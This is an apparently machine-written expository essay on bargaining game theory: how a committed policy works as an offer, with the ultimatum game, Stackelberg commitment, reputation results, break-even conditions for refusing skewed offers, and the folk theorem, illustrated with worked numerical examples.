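# Treating another agent's committed policy as an offer: when to accept it, when to reject it, and what rejection does to later offers

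## How a policy can be an offer

In game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, a player can sometimes fix its policy, meaning its whole way of playing, before the other player decides anything. For example, a shop posts a price and refuses to haggle, a union's leaders promise their members a certain wage and will lose their posts if they settle for less, or a computer program follows the code its author wrote. The other player does best in that game by giving whichever reply earns it the most. But a player who can count on getting that reply has no reason to fix a policy that leaves the other player more than a little. The other player can therefore treat the policy as an offer. It can accept by giving the reply that earns it the most, or reject by giving a reply that hurts both players, in the hope of getting a better offer.

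### The ultimatum game

The simplest setting for the problem is the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, here 10 dollars, with a responder. If she accepts, each gets the share he proposed, and if she rejects, both get nothing. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, write the proposal as two non-negative shares, x for the proposer and y for the responder, which add up to the sum p. The responder then chooses δ(x, y), which is 1 if she accepts and 0 if she rejects, and the payoffs are δx and δy.

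Rejecting an offer of 2 dollars is an action, a choice made at one point in the game, whereas a policy specifies what an agent does after every possible history of play. The proposer moves once, at the start, so his policy is simply an offer. The responder's policy must include an answer to each offer he might make. In whole cents, there are 1,001 possible offers from nothing to 10 dollars, so she has 2 to the power of 1,001 possible policies. Most analyses consider only threshold policies, in which she accepts any offer of at least a certain amount and rejects anything less.

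A best response is the reply that gives an agent its highest payoff against a given policy. Two policies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so neither agent can gain by changing its policy alone.

Backward induction solves the game by starting from the last move. The responder accepts any offer of at least one cent, because rejecting it would leave her with nothing. The proposer can work this out, so he has no reason to offer more than one cent, and he keeps 9.99 dollars. An offer of nothing leaves the responder indifferent, which allows a second solution where she accepts it and he keeps the whole 10 dollars. *Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) notes that she never gets more than one cent in any solution of this kind.

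Yet every split of the 10 dollars is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium. In the equilibria that Zamir (2000) describes in *Rationality and Emotions in Ultimatum Bargaining*, the proposer offers some amount, and the responder's policy is to accept that amount or more and refuse anything less. Suppose the amount is 4 dollars. The proposer would get nothing by offering less and would keep less by offering more. The responder cannot gain by changing her policy either, because the only offer she sees is 4 dollars and she already accepts it. The same reasoning holds for any other amount. In the version that Gale and colleagues study, with a pie of 40 units and offers from 1 to 40, there are exactly forty equilibria in threshold policies, one per offer.

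Subgame perfection, a requirement that Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965, separates the one-cent solution from the rest. A plan must be optimal at every point of the game, including points that play never reaches. The responder's vow to refuse 3 dollars can be part of a Nash equilibrium because it costs her nothing as long as nobody offers 3 dollars. If someone does, keeping the vow costs her 3 dollars, so subgame perfection rules it out.

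All of this assumes that the responder decides when the offer arrives. Suppose instead that the proposer sees her bind herself, before he makes his offer, to refuse anything under 9.99 dollars. His best response would be to offer 9.99 dollars and keep one cent, which reverses the earlier result even though the sum of money and the moves are the same.

People in laboratory versions of the game often turn down small offers, but some may simply prefer nothing to an insulting share, so their refusals alone do not show that they are trying to change later offers. The mathematician Ethan Akin separates the two cases in *Card Hero* (2021), a letter to the journal Inference. Bob offers Alice 1 point out of 100. If she refuses because she would rather they both get zero, the points do not measure what she wants. If the points do measure what she wants, she has no reason to refuse in a single game,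 since 1 is better than 0. In repeated play she may have an excellent reason, because repeatedly turning down low offers lets Bob know that he must raise them. On Akin's reading, payoffs count everything an agent cares about, including spite and fairness, so a rejection is a real loss that only its effect on other offers can make up for.

### Commitment

The rules of the ultimatum game make the proposer's offer final. In ordinary bargaining, somebody has to make it final, which is difficult. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a study of bargaining and deterrence, imagines a buyer who values a house at 20,000 dollars and wants it for 16,000. He can say that he will pay no more, but the seller knows he could say so even if it were untrue. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than 16,000, and he forfeits 5,000 if he does. Buying at 17,000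 would now cost him 22,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so he will refuse. The seller can then either accept 16,000 or keep the house.

An agent commits to a policy by fixing it so that the other party can see it and the agent cannot, or will not, depart from it. Both conditions are necessary. If the seller never hears of the bet, it restricts the buyer without influencing the seller. And if the third party is easy to reach, Schelling points out, the seller can offer that person a modest sum to release the buyer.

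Commitment turns open-ended bargaining into a game of two moves. One agent, the committer, binds itself to a policy, and the other, the responder, then decides how to play against it. The responder is then wholly responsible for the outcome, even though it may have very few options.

### A skewed offer in the prisoner's dilemma

The ultimatum game ends after one answer. Most dealings last longer, and an agent's policy can be to accept some things and reject others. The example that best fits the question is in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013), a short post on negotiation between agents that know each other's source code.

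It is based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 2. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, a player gets more by defecting whatever the other does (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 2 instead of 0 if the other defects), but two defectors each get less than two cooperators.

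The players meet for four rounds. The responder runs the committer's code and finds that its policy is to cooperate in three rounds and defect in one, provided the responder cooperates in all four. If the committer predicts from the responder's code that the responder won't cooperate in all four, the committer defects in every round.

| Outcome | Responder, total | Committer, total | Responder, per round | Committer, per round |
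|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responder accepts | 9 | 14 | 2.25 | 3.5 |
| Responder rejects | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Both always cooperate | 12 | 12 | 3 | 3 |

Both players do better under the skewed policy than under mutual defection, but the committer gains 1.5 per round and the responder gains 0.25, so the committer gets six sevenths of the total gain.

Yudkowsky considers it obvious that a rational agent should refuse, even though refusing gets it 8 instead of 9 in this encounter. His reason is that other agents can also read the responder's code. If they see that it settles for 9, they will offer it only bargains of this sort and never the 12 that both could have had. It is a large step from this argument to the conclusion that refusing is obviously right, and most of the dispute over committed policies is about whether that step is justified.

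The set-up gives the committer foresight so that the responder can't gain from a surprise defection. Suppose the committer could only react to moves already made, and opened by cooperating. A responder that defected in the first round would collect 5 and then 2 in each remaining round, for a total of 11, and accepting would no longer be the best response. A committer that reads the responder's code foresees the defection and doesn't open by cooperating. Very long play also addresses the problem. As Akin notes in the Inference letter, the payoffs of any limited number of early rounds drop out of the long-run average, so a single surprise is worth almost nothing and the per-round figures are what matter.

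Nobody has established that 3 each is fair. Different agents' payoffs have no common scale, and doubling all of one player's numbers wouldn't change that player's choices. Yudkowsky grants this and assumes that some definition of fairness is available. Equal payoffs are a natural target here because the game is symmetric, but accepting and rejecting can be defined without deciding what is fair.

### The policy as a menu

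Once the committer has fixed its policy, each reply open to the responder leads to a definite pair of payoffs. Let u_R(ρ, π) and u_C(ρ, π) be the payoffs to the responder and the committer when the committer's policy is π and the responder's reply is ρ. The menu of π is the set of all pairs (u_R, u_C) that the responder can reach by varying ρ with π fixed. In Schelling's similar treatment of conditional commitments, a player who has bound himself to a particular answer for each of the other's moves leaves the other a choice between only a few cells of the payoff table.

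Leaving aside replies that toss coins, the skewed policy has a menu of five pairs. With the responder's payoff first, cooperating in all four rounds gives (2.25, 3.5). Every other plan meets a committer that defects throughout, so the result depends only on how many rounds the responder cooperates in regardless:

- in none, (2, 2);
- in one, (1.5, 2.75);
- in two, (1, 3.5);
- in three, (0.5, 4.25).

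The pair (3, 3) is missing. No reply to this policy reaches it, however clever.

An agent accepts the offer by playing its best response to the committer's policy, which here means taking the pair with 2.25. It rejects, or refuses, the offer by playing something else, which lowers both its own payoff and the committer's, in order to change which policies committers offer. The fallback payoff is what each side gets while the rejection lasts, here 2 each.

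Not every departure from the best response is a rejection. A responder that cooperates in two rounds against constant defection loses 1.25 per round compared with accepting, and the committer loses nothing. If it cooperates in three, the committer gets more than it would from acceptance. Cooperating in one round is a rejection, but a poor one, because the responder loses 0.75 to reduce the committer's payoff by the same amount. If the responder always defects, it loses 0.25 and the committer loses 1.5. Of the possible rejections, this is the least harmful to the responder and the most harmful to the committer, which explains why discussions of the example hardly consider any other.

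A responder that rejects wants a different menu, rather than a better item on the same one. For example, a committer might cooperate in all four rounds with any responder that does the same. That policy's menu includes (3, 3), and the responder's best response leads to it.

### What a rejection needs in order to work

A rejection can act as an incentive only if three conditions hold. The rejection must leave the committer worse off, the committer (or an agent like it) must notice or foresee it, and whoever chooses the policy must be able to choose another.

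How much the committer loses from a rejection depends on what else it can do. In Yudkowsky's example, a buyer of paperclips insists on an unfairly low price, and the seller might respond by agreeing to the price but selling only half as many. This does the buyer no harm if another shop will sell the other half on the same terms. In the prisoner's dilemma example, the committer drops from 3.5 to 2 per round only because it has nobody else to play with in the meantime.

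A refusal can influence a proposer who notices it or foresees it. In Akin's example, Bob sees Alice reject his low offers and adjusts them. In the source-code example, the agents can foresee a refusal, so it can affect their choices before anyone has played a round. But if an anonymous responder turns down a single offer, and the proposer could not have predicted it and will never hear of it again, she loses her share without influencing anyone.

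As for the last condition, the party that carries out a policy need not be the party that chose it. Schelling describes a purchasing agent whose board of directors has authorized him to pay at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. Turning the agent away doesn't change his current instructions, but it may change the next ones if the directors look at which purchases fell through. If nobody will revise the policy whatever happens to it, a responder that rejects it gets 2 instead of 2.25 for as long as the two keep playing, and gains nothing in return.

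### Offers and threats

A harsh policy is a threat only if it carries out harm its author would not otherwise want. Schelling similarly describes a threat as a declaration that one will do, if the occasion arises, what one would plainly prefer not to do. Examples are calling a costly strike over a few cents of wages and bumping a car that does not yield. He suggests the word "warning" for a statement of what the speaker would have reason to do anyway, such as calling the police on a trespasser.

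By this test the skewed policy is a harsh offer. If the responder rejects it, the committer defects, which a player facing a defector would do even without a policy, because defecting gets 2 and cooperating gets 0. The responder then gets what both players would have got if neither had proposed anything. The part of the policy that goes against the committer's immediate interest is its promise to cooperate in three rounds, where it gets 3 instead of the 5 it would get by defecting.

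Suppose the game also has a third move that leaves both players with 0, and the committer vows to play it in every round against anyone who does not cooperate throughout. Carrying out the vow would hurt the committer too, but if the responder believes it, the committer can demand far more than before. It could cooperate in one round and defect in three, which would give the responder 0.75 per round and the committer 4.5. Accepting would still be the responder's best response, because refusing would leave it with 0. But 0.75 is well below the 2 it would have had without a bargain, whereas accepting in the first version left it above 2.

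The distinction between an offer and a threat is less clear than these two cases suggest. A responder that vows to reject skewed offers commits to giving up 0.25 per round that it would rather have, and on Schelling's wording that vow is itself a threat. It differs from the vow to play the destructive move because withholding cooperation leaves the other side with the payoff it would have had without a bargain, while the destructive move leaves it with less. This difference is clear in a game with a payoff table. In a wage dispute or a standoff between two states, however, the parties may disagree about what would have happened without a bargain, and each can then describe its own threat as a mere refusal.

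There are serious arguments for four responses to a committed policy. The responder can accept, because the policy is already fixed and only the reply is left to choose. It can reject, losing a little in the present rounds to get a better policy in later ones. It can refuse skewed offers by a rule fixed in advance, which committers can read before choosing their policies, so that they gain nothing by making such offers. Or it can accept an unfair bargain only when that bargain leaves the committer with less than a fair one would have.

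## The case for accepting: the policy is fixed, so play the best reply

The simplest answer is to accept. In the four-round prisoner's dilemma, refusing the skewed policy lowers the responder's payoff by 0.25 per round, with no offsetting benefit.

The argument for accepting assumes that the committer will not change its policy because of the reply, and that the payoffs include everything the responder cares about. If both assumptions hold, the unfairness of the split gives the responder no reason to refuse beyond what the payoffs already include.

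Accepting also requires less knowledge than rejecting. A responder needs only the committer's policy and its own payoffs to find its best response, but to reject sensibly it must also know how much the committer will lose, what a fair offer would have been, and whether anyone who chooses policies will notice the rejection.

### What commitment is worth

Economists call a game in which one side fixes its play and the other then responds a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in the 1930s described a firm that gains by fixing its output before its rival does. They call the committer the leader and the responder the follower. Conitzer and Sandholm (2006), in *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit to*, use a small example, with the committer's payoff first:

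| | Responder plays Left | Responder plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Committer plays Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Committer plays Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Without commitment, the committer plays Up, because Up earns it 1 more than Down whatever the responder does. The responder expects this and plays Left, so the committer gets 2 and the responder gets 1.

Now suppose the committer can bind itself to play Down. The responder's best response is Right, and the committer gets 3. The committer gains by giving up the action that was better for it whatever the responder did, because the commitment changes the responder's best response.

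The committer can do better still by committing to a mixture that plays Up with probability p and Down otherwise. The responder then gets p on average from Left and 1 − p from Right, so it plays Right as long as p is below one half. The committer gets 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p on average, which is 3.49 at p = 0.49 and approaches 3.5 as p approaches one half.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, note that randomizing doesn't help a committer if responders see the drawn action before replying. It helps when responders know the mixture but not the draw, as when they know only how often the committer plays each action over the long run.

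Committing to a single action can be harmful. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, a player who commits to heads loses every time. Being able to commit to a mixture of actions removes this danger. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) shows that when a committer may choose any mixture and the responder plays a best response, the committer's equilibrium payoffs are, as a set, at least as high as its payoffs in the Nash equilibria of the game without commitment. It proves the same for correlated equilibria, in which a shared signal coordinates the players. Part of the reason is that the committer can always commit to the mixture it would have played in its favourite Nash equilibrium, and the responder's equilibrium reply is still a best response to that mixture.

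The theorem covers only the committer's payoff. In the example, the responder gets 1 without commitment, 1 when the committer commits to Down, and 0.51 when it commits to the 0.49 mixture. A committer that can count on a best response can therefore reduce the responder's payoff by nearly half.

### How little a refusal costs the responder

Against any of these mixtures, the responder can reject by playing Left. The committer then gets 1 + p instead of 3 + p, so it always loses 2. The responder's loss depends on the mixture:

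| Probability of Up | Committer, if accepted | Responder, if it accepts | Responder's loss from refusing | Committer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 3.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.40 | 3.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| 0.49 | 3.49 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 2.00 |

At 0.49, rejecting lowers the responder's payoff by 0.02 and the committer's by a hundred times as much. This kind of imbalance tends to arise because, if the responder clearly preferred the reply that the committer wants, the committer could usually shift its policy a little further in its own favour and still get that reply. The committer stops only when the responder is almost indifferent or when further shifts would gain the committer nothing. The one-cent offer in the ultimatum game arises for the same reason.

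Sauerberg and Oesterheld give a more elaborate case, in which the committer can also promise payments. Without commitment, the committer gets 0 and the responder gets 2. The committer's best plan is to mix two actions and promise to pay 1 if a certain outcome occurs. The responder then gets two thirds whichever of its three replies it picks. The committer gets one third if the responder picks the reply the committer hopes for, and loses one third otherwise.

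By this argument, the responder should accept however small the loss from rejecting, because even a loss of 0.02 gains the responder nothing. But the prediction that responders will accept is fragile because the loss is so small. If the payoff table leaves out anything worth more than 0.02 to the responder, such as irritation or a small mistake about the odds, the responder may well play Left, and the committer gets 1.49 instead of 3.49.

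At exactly one half, both replies earn the responder 0.5, so its payoffs don't determine which it will choose. Sauerberg and Oesterheld adopt the standard assumption that the responder breaks ties in the committer's favour, because without it there may be no best commitment. If the responder broke ties the other way, the committer would do better with 0.499 than with 0.49, better still with 0.4999, and so on.

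Assuming that the responder breaks ties in the committer's favor makes almost no difference to what a careful committer can get here, since it can get 3.499 without the assumption and 3.5 with it. But this is a substantial assumption about the responder, which at a tie can lower the committer's payoff by 2 without lowering its own. A committer that commits to exactly one half and is wrong about how the responder breaks ties gets 1.5, less than the 2 it would have had without committing.

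Lin and Chen (2025), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, study how much a committer can lose when the responder learns from past rounds and only roughly plays its best response. The responder's regret is the difference between what the best fixed way of replying would have earned and what the responder actually earned. They show that a committer that keeps to one well-chosen policy can secure the Stackelberg payoff (the most it could get from a responder that always plays a best response), minus an amount proportional to the square root of the average regret per round.

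The example shows where a square root can come from. Suppose the responder loses an average of 0.01 per round through mistakes. Against the 0.49 mixture, it loses 0.02 with each mistake, so it can play Left half the time, which reduces the committer's payoff to 2.49. Against a mixture with p = 0.4, it loses 0.20 with each mistake, so it can play Left only one time in twenty, and the committer gets at least 3.3. If the committer stops short of one half by an amount m, it gives up m directly and up to 0.01/m through the responder's mistakes. The total is smallest when m is 0.1, the square root of 0.01. A committer that doubts its responder will reliably choose the best reply should therefore offer it more.

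Lin and Chen also give a reason to respond well. Some learners have low regret in a stricter sense, meaning they could not have done much better by replacing one of their actions with another every time they used it. A committer can get hardly more than the Stackelberg payoff against these learners, even if it knows the learning algorithm and varies its own play. But Lin and Chen construct a game in which the committer gets much more against cruder learners, which favour whichever action has had the highest average payoff so far. So a responder that plays its best response may get little, but it is protected from doing worse.

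### Why a threat to refuse is not credible

Since the responder loses so little by refusing, it might threaten to refuse. Before the committer chooses, the responder declares that it will play Left against any policy that includes Up. If the committer believed this, it would commit to Down, and the responder would get 1 instead of 0.51.

The standard objection to the threat is Selten's requirement of subgame perfection. Suppose the committer ignores the declaration and binds itself to the 0.49 mixture. Carrying out the threat would then lower the responder's payoff by 0.02 and could no longer change the committer's choice. A responder that cares only about its payoff will therefore play Right, and a committer that can work this out has no reason to heed the declaration. Even a very small loss is enough to make the responder back down when it gains nothing in return.

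Repetition need not make up for the loss from rejecting an offer, as Selten's chain-store paradox of 1978 shows. In the version in Wolitzky's *Lecture 9* (2024), from a graduate course at MIT, a chain store meets a series of possible competitors, one after another. If a competitor enters, the store can accommodate it, which gives the store 0 and the competitor a profit, or fight it, in which case each loses 1. If the competitor stays out, the store gets more than 1. Fighting is therefore a rejection, meant to discourage later competitors.

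When the last competitor enters, there is nobody left to discourage, so the store accommodates. The last competitor will therefore enter whatever happened before, so fighting the second-to-last would discourage nobody either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier competitor, so every competitor enters and the store never fights.

Wolitzky explains why people call this a paradox. If the store has fought the first 100 of 1,000 competitors, it's hard to believe that the next one should still enter with confidence after watching the prediction fail 100 times. The argument relies on everyone being certain that the store only maximizes profit. Wolitzky shows that if competitors think there is even a small chance that the store always fights, they stay out until the last few rounds, and the number of those rounds doesn't depend on how long the series is.

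The credibility objection applies to committers as well as to responders. A committer that has merely announced Down would earn 1 more by playing Up when the time comes, so a responder has no reason to believe the announcement. The case for accepting therefore requires either that something binding, such as a contract or a published program, fixes the policy, or that responders have some other reason to expect the committer to follow it.

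### How reputation can stand in for a binding commitment

*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) studies a long-lived player who faces a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and has seen all the earlier rounds. The opponents assign some positive probability, however small, to the long-lived player being a type that always plays the single action it would most like to commit to. In every Nash equilibrium, a sufficiently patient long-lived player then gets at least almost its Stackelberg payoff, even if it is an ordinary payoff maximizer with no binding commitment.

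The proof is a counting argument, and the two-by-two game is enough to show it. In that game, the best single action to commit to is Down, which is worth 3. Suppose responders start with a 1 percent belief that the committer is the type that always plays Down, and the committer does play Down in every round.

1. A responder plays Left only if it thinks the chance of Down is one half or less.
2. The fixed type was certain to play Down. So if Down comes up when the responder gave it a chance of one half or less, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability that the committer is the fixed type.
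3. That probability never falls while the committer keeps playing Down, and it can't exceed 1. Starting from 0.01, six doublings bring it to 0.64, and there is no room for a seventh.
4. So at most six responders ever play Left. The committer gets 1 in each of those rounds and 3 in all the others.

In the worst case, the six bad rounds all come at the start, where they count most. Manea (2016) gives the general bound in *Reputation*, another set of MIT lecture slides. With a discount factor δ (the weight of the next round relative to this one) and at most k bad rounds, the committer's average payoff is at least δ^k times the Stackelberg payoff plus (1 − δ^k) times the lowest payoff it can get while playing its chosen action. Here k is 6 and the two payoffs are 3 and 1, so the bound is 2.06 when δ is 0.9, 2.88 at 0.99 and 2.99 at 0.999.

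Responders' starting belief has little effect on the number of bad rounds. If they think the fixed type is a one-in-a-million possibility, the number rises only from 6 to 19. The other types they consider possible don't matter.

No equilibrium can give an ordinary committer less than the bound, because it could secure that much by playing Down forever, but another strategy may earn it more. The responders also need not end up believing that they face the fixed type. Wolitzky points out that expecting Down in the coming round is enough, since that makes Right their best response.

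The six who play Left doubt that the other agent will play Down, and Left is their best response given that doubt. None of them is rejecting in order to get better offers later, and a responder accepts once it is convinced that the other agent will play Down.

The 1989 theorem covers only commitments to a single action, so it guarantees the committer nearly 3, not 3.5. Fudenberg and Levine extended it to mixtures in 1992, but responders take much longer to learn a mixture, because they must tell a committer that plays Up 49 percent of the time from one that plays it 51 percent of the time. Gossner's 2011 proof, which Wolitzky outlines, limits the total error in the responders' predictions. For this game with a 1 percent starting belief, that method caps the average number of bad rounds at about 23,000 if the committer plays Up 49 percent of the time, but at about 230 if it plays Up 40 percent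 of the time. A committer that has to build its reputation therefore has another reason not to choose a mixture that leaves the responder almost indifferent.

These results all require a committer that expects to play for a long time. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) stresses this condition. Six bad rounds matter little when thousands of good ones follow, but the good ones may never come if an unconvinced responder can end the game permanently.

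Reputation also fixes a policy less firmly than a contract does. Wolitzky describes a 2004 proof by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson for cases where responders see only noisy evidence of what the committer did. Once responders are nearly sure the policy is fixed, an occasional lapse barely changes their minds. A committer that isn't bound to the policy therefore lapses from time to time, and over a very long run its reputation gradually disappears. This is compatible with the earlier bound because discounting gives most of the weight to the early rounds. But for a responder who arrives late, a long good record is weaker evidence of a fixed policy than it looks.

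### When responders see actions but not the reasons for them

Many policies worth committing to are conditional, like the skewed policy in the prisoner's dilemma. A committer that defected just as often but at random would give the other player no reason to cooperate.

Luo and Wolitzky (2024), in *Marginal Reputation*, ask whether a committer can build a reputation for a conditional policy when responders see its past actions but not what prompted them. In their deterrence example, each responder either cooperates or attacks. The committer receives a private signal of the responder's action, correct with probability p, and then accommodates or fights. Later responders see only whether it fought. The committer would most like to be known for fighting exactly when its signal indicates an attack.

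A record of fighting half the time fits two policies: the committer may be fighting in response to attacks, or it may be fighting at random. The best response is to cooperate in the first case and attack in the second. The older theorems guarantee a committer in this position almost nothing.

Luo and Wolitzky show that the answer depends on the committer's own payoffs. The committer gets 1 from accommodating after a peaceful signal, 0 from fighting after a hostile one, x from fighting after a peaceful one, and y from accommodating after a hostile one, where x and y are both between 0 and 1. For a given frequency of fighting, moving one fight from a hostile signal to a peaceful one replaces payoffs of 1 and 0 with x and y. If x + y is less than 1, this lowers the committer's total payoff, so any committer that fights at that frequency will prefer to fight after hostile signals. Responders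 can work this out, and they can learn what they need to know from the record of actions alone. A patient committer is then guaranteed at least about p, its Stackelberg payoff.

If x + y is more than 1, the committer prefers to fight when nobody has attacked. Responders can work this out, so they attack. When they think the committer is unlikely to be bound to the deterrent policy, its payoff falls close to 1 − p + py, the lowest level they can hold it to. With p at 0.95 and y at 0.5, the committer gets about 0.53 if x is 0.7, compared with 0.95 if x is 0.3.

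The advice to play the best response to the policy assumes that the policy is known. A responder may know exactly how often the committer has fought or defected and still not know the policy. To infer the rest of it, the responder has to consider what the committer would have gained by doing the same things for other reasons.

### The responder's stake in later offers

Fudenberg and Levine's responders, like those in the deterrence example, play once and leave. That is why accepting is right for each of them and why the committer's position is so strong.

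Suppose that many responders face the 0.49 mixture in turn, and that the committer would switch to Down if enough of them played Left. Each one that played Left would lose 0.02, and after the switch every later responder would get 1 instead of 0.51. As a group, they might gain a great deal from refusing. But a responder that plays only once would lose the 0.02 and get none of the later gain of 0.49, so each one accepts.

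Wolitzky notes that the 1989 theorem fails in general for responders that will meet the committer again. The case for accepting is therefore as strong as the assumption that the responder has no stake in later offers. That assumption is close to the truth for a traveller buying one meal in a town she will never revisit.

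## Rejecting now to get better terms later

A customer who eats at the same restaurant every week, unlike a passing traveller, can benefit later from refusing tonight's prices. If she walks out, she misses a dinner, but if the owner lowers his prices as a result, she saves money every week afterwards. Whether refusing is worthwhile depends on how much she loses each time, how long she must keep refusing, and how likely the owner is to lower his prices.

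### The break-even condition

Let a be the responder's payoff per round from accepting, d its fallback payoff, and f its payoff under the better policy it hopes for. In the prisoner's dilemma with the skewed policy, a is 2.25, d is 2 and f is 3, if we use the averages from the four-round game as the payoffs per round of a relationship with no fixed end. Let D be the discount factor. At D = 0.95, a payoff ten rounds away counts for about 60 percent as much as the same payoff now. D can also stand for the chance of another round.

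Suppose the responder refuses for k rounds, after which the committer yields with probability q and offers the better policy for good. If payoffs are scaled so that getting a in every round is worth exactly a, the first k rounds have a total weight of 1 − D^k, and all later rounds together have a weight of D^k. If the committer does not yield, the responder goes on refusing forever. The plan is then worth

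(1 − D^k)d + D^k[qf + (1 − q)d] = d + qD^k(f − d),

which is more than a when

qD^k > (a − d)/(f − d).

The right-hand side is the payoff lost by refusing, divided by the amount success would add to the fallback payoff. Here it is 0.25. With D = 0.95 and k = 10, D^k is about 0.60, so q must exceed about 0.42.

A responder that gives in after round k if the committer has not yielded gets a from then on instead of d. This plan is worth (1 − D^k)d + D^k[qf + (1 − q)a], which is more than a when

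q > (a − d)(1 − D^k) / [D^k(f − a)].

With the same numbers, q only needs to exceed about 0.22. The table shows how the two thresholds change with patience and the length of the refusal.

| D | Rounds of refusal | q needed if refusal is permanent | q needed if the responder then gives in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
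| 0.99 | 10 | 0.28 | 0.04 |

At D = 0.95, a refusal that must last more than 27 rounds is not worthwhile, even if the committer is certain to yield at the end.

Giving in always has the lower threshold, which favors it, but q may differ between the two plans because a committer that expects the responder to give in has less reason to yield. Permanent refusal would put more pressure on the committer, but it is harder to believe. If ten rounds have failed and the committer will clearly never yield, the responder gets 2 per round by continuing to refuse and 2.25 by giving in.

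### How long to keep refusing

The responder can decide each round whether to refuse once more, instead of settling on k at the start. It loses 0.25 by refusing once more. If the committer then yields, the responder gains 0.75 in every later round, which at D = 0.95 is worth 0.75 × 0.95/0.05 = 14.25 in total. So another refusal is worthwhile if its chance of making the committer yield is above 0.25/14.25, or about 1.75 percent.

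This calculation leaves out the losses from earlier refusals but includes their failure, which is evidence about the committer. Suppose the responder starts out thinking it equally likely that the policy can never change and that the committer has a 10 percent chance of yielding after each refusal. Each failure makes the first possibility more likely. After 14 failures, the next refusal has a 1.86 percent chance of succeeding, so the responder should refuse again. After 15, the chance is 1.71 percent, and the responder should accept. A responder that follows this plan gets the better terms about 40 percent of the time.

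### The committer's side of the calculation

Compared with accepting, ten rounds of refusal reduce the responder's total payoff by about 2.0 in present value and the committer's by about 12.0. But acceptance is up to the responder, so the committer can only choose between yielding, which gives it 3 per round, and holding out, which gives it 2 per round during the refusal and 3.5 per round afterwards if the responder gives in.

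The committer therefore loses 1 by holding out for one more round. If the responder then gives in, the committer gains 0.5 in each later round, worth 9.5 in total. It should hold out only if it thinks the chance that the responder will give in is above 1/9.5, or about 10.5 percent. In this example, the responder needed only a 1.75 percent chance of success to justify refusing.

Refusing is harder to justify when the committer is less greedy. If it defected in one round out of eight, the responder would get 2.625 per round by accepting. Another refusal would then be justified only if it had about an 8.8 percent chance of bringing better terms, five times the chance needed before.

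The committer's choice also depends on how long it expects the refusal to last. Suppose it knows that the responder will refuse for exactly ten rounds and then accept. Holding out is worth 2.90 per round on average, so the committer should yield at once and take 3. But if it has already held out for three rounds, only seven remain, and holding out is now worth 3.05. A refusal of known length therefore either works immediately or fails, and a refusal of seven rounds or fewer fails from the start. If a committer yields in the middle of a long refusal, it must have been unsure how long the refusal would last.

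Neither side needs to know the other's limit in advance. In his Inference letter, Akin imagines that Alice will accept no fewer than 40 of 100 points and Bob no fewer than 50. Through repeated offers and rejections, they can find a division that gives Alice between 40 and 50.

All this assumes that the committer can yield to one responder without yielding to others. Suppose several others currently accept the skewed policy but would all demand the better one if they saw the refuser get it. The committer would gain 1 per round by ending the refusal but lose 0.5 per round on each of the others. With three or more others, it does better to let the refusal continue forever.

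### What repetition makes credible

In the chain-store game, everyone knew which round would be the last, and reasoning backward from that round showed that the threat to fight was not credible. A threat can be credible when there is no known last round. Suppose that both players in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate until one of them defects, after which both defect forever. A player that defects gets 5 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round, so it loses by defecting if D is above two thirds. The punishment is credible because defecting is the best reply to a player that always defects, so neither player can gain by abandoning the punishment alone.

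The same device can support the skewed bargain. In this version, the responder always cooperates, the committer defects every fourth round, and any other move by either player leads to permanent defection. The responder has the strongest incentive to deviate in the round just before the committer defects, because defecting then gives it 5 instead of 3 and the next round would have given it 0 anyway. It still does better by cooperating if D is above about 0.93. At D = 0.95, then, the fair and skewed bargains are both subgame-perfect equilibria.

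Both are instances of a general result called the folk theorem. A player's minimax payoff, which is 2 in this game, is the most it can secure when the others try to keep its payoff as low as possible. According to the folk theorem, players who are patient enough can sustain, in a Nash equilibrium, any combination of average payoffs that some pattern of play could produce and that gives each player more than its minimax payoff. The name covers a family of theorems. According to *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”*, an online essay, game theorists knew them in the 1950s but did not write them up until the 1970s.

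When the game is repeated, a responder's threat to refuse can therefore be credible. It can insist on 3 each if both players expect it to, but a committer can just as credibly insist on 3.5 for itself. The theorem doesn't show that either outcome is more likely.

The essay explains an example that shows how bad an equilibrium can be. A hundred prisoners each have a dial that goes from 30 to 100, and the temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of the dials. Everyone wants it to be cooler, so in a single round everyone would choose 30. But suppose play continues indefinitely, and everyone follows the rule of choosing 99 until someone deviates, then 100 forever. A prisoner who turns his dial down to 30 lowers the temperature to 98.31 for one round. After that, the others set their dials to 100, and the temperature is 99.3 even if he stays at 30. He is worse off than if he had kept choosing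 99, so the rule is a Nash equilibrium.

One reader of the essay objected that the rule is not subgame perfect. Once everyone is choosing 100 forever, any prisoner would gain by turning his own dial down, because no further punishment is possible. A version with a one-round punishment avoids this problem. A prisoner who refuses to join in the punishment lowers the temperature by 0.7 now but prolongs the punishment by a round, which makes that extra round 1 degree hotter. He does better to join in if D is above 0.7.

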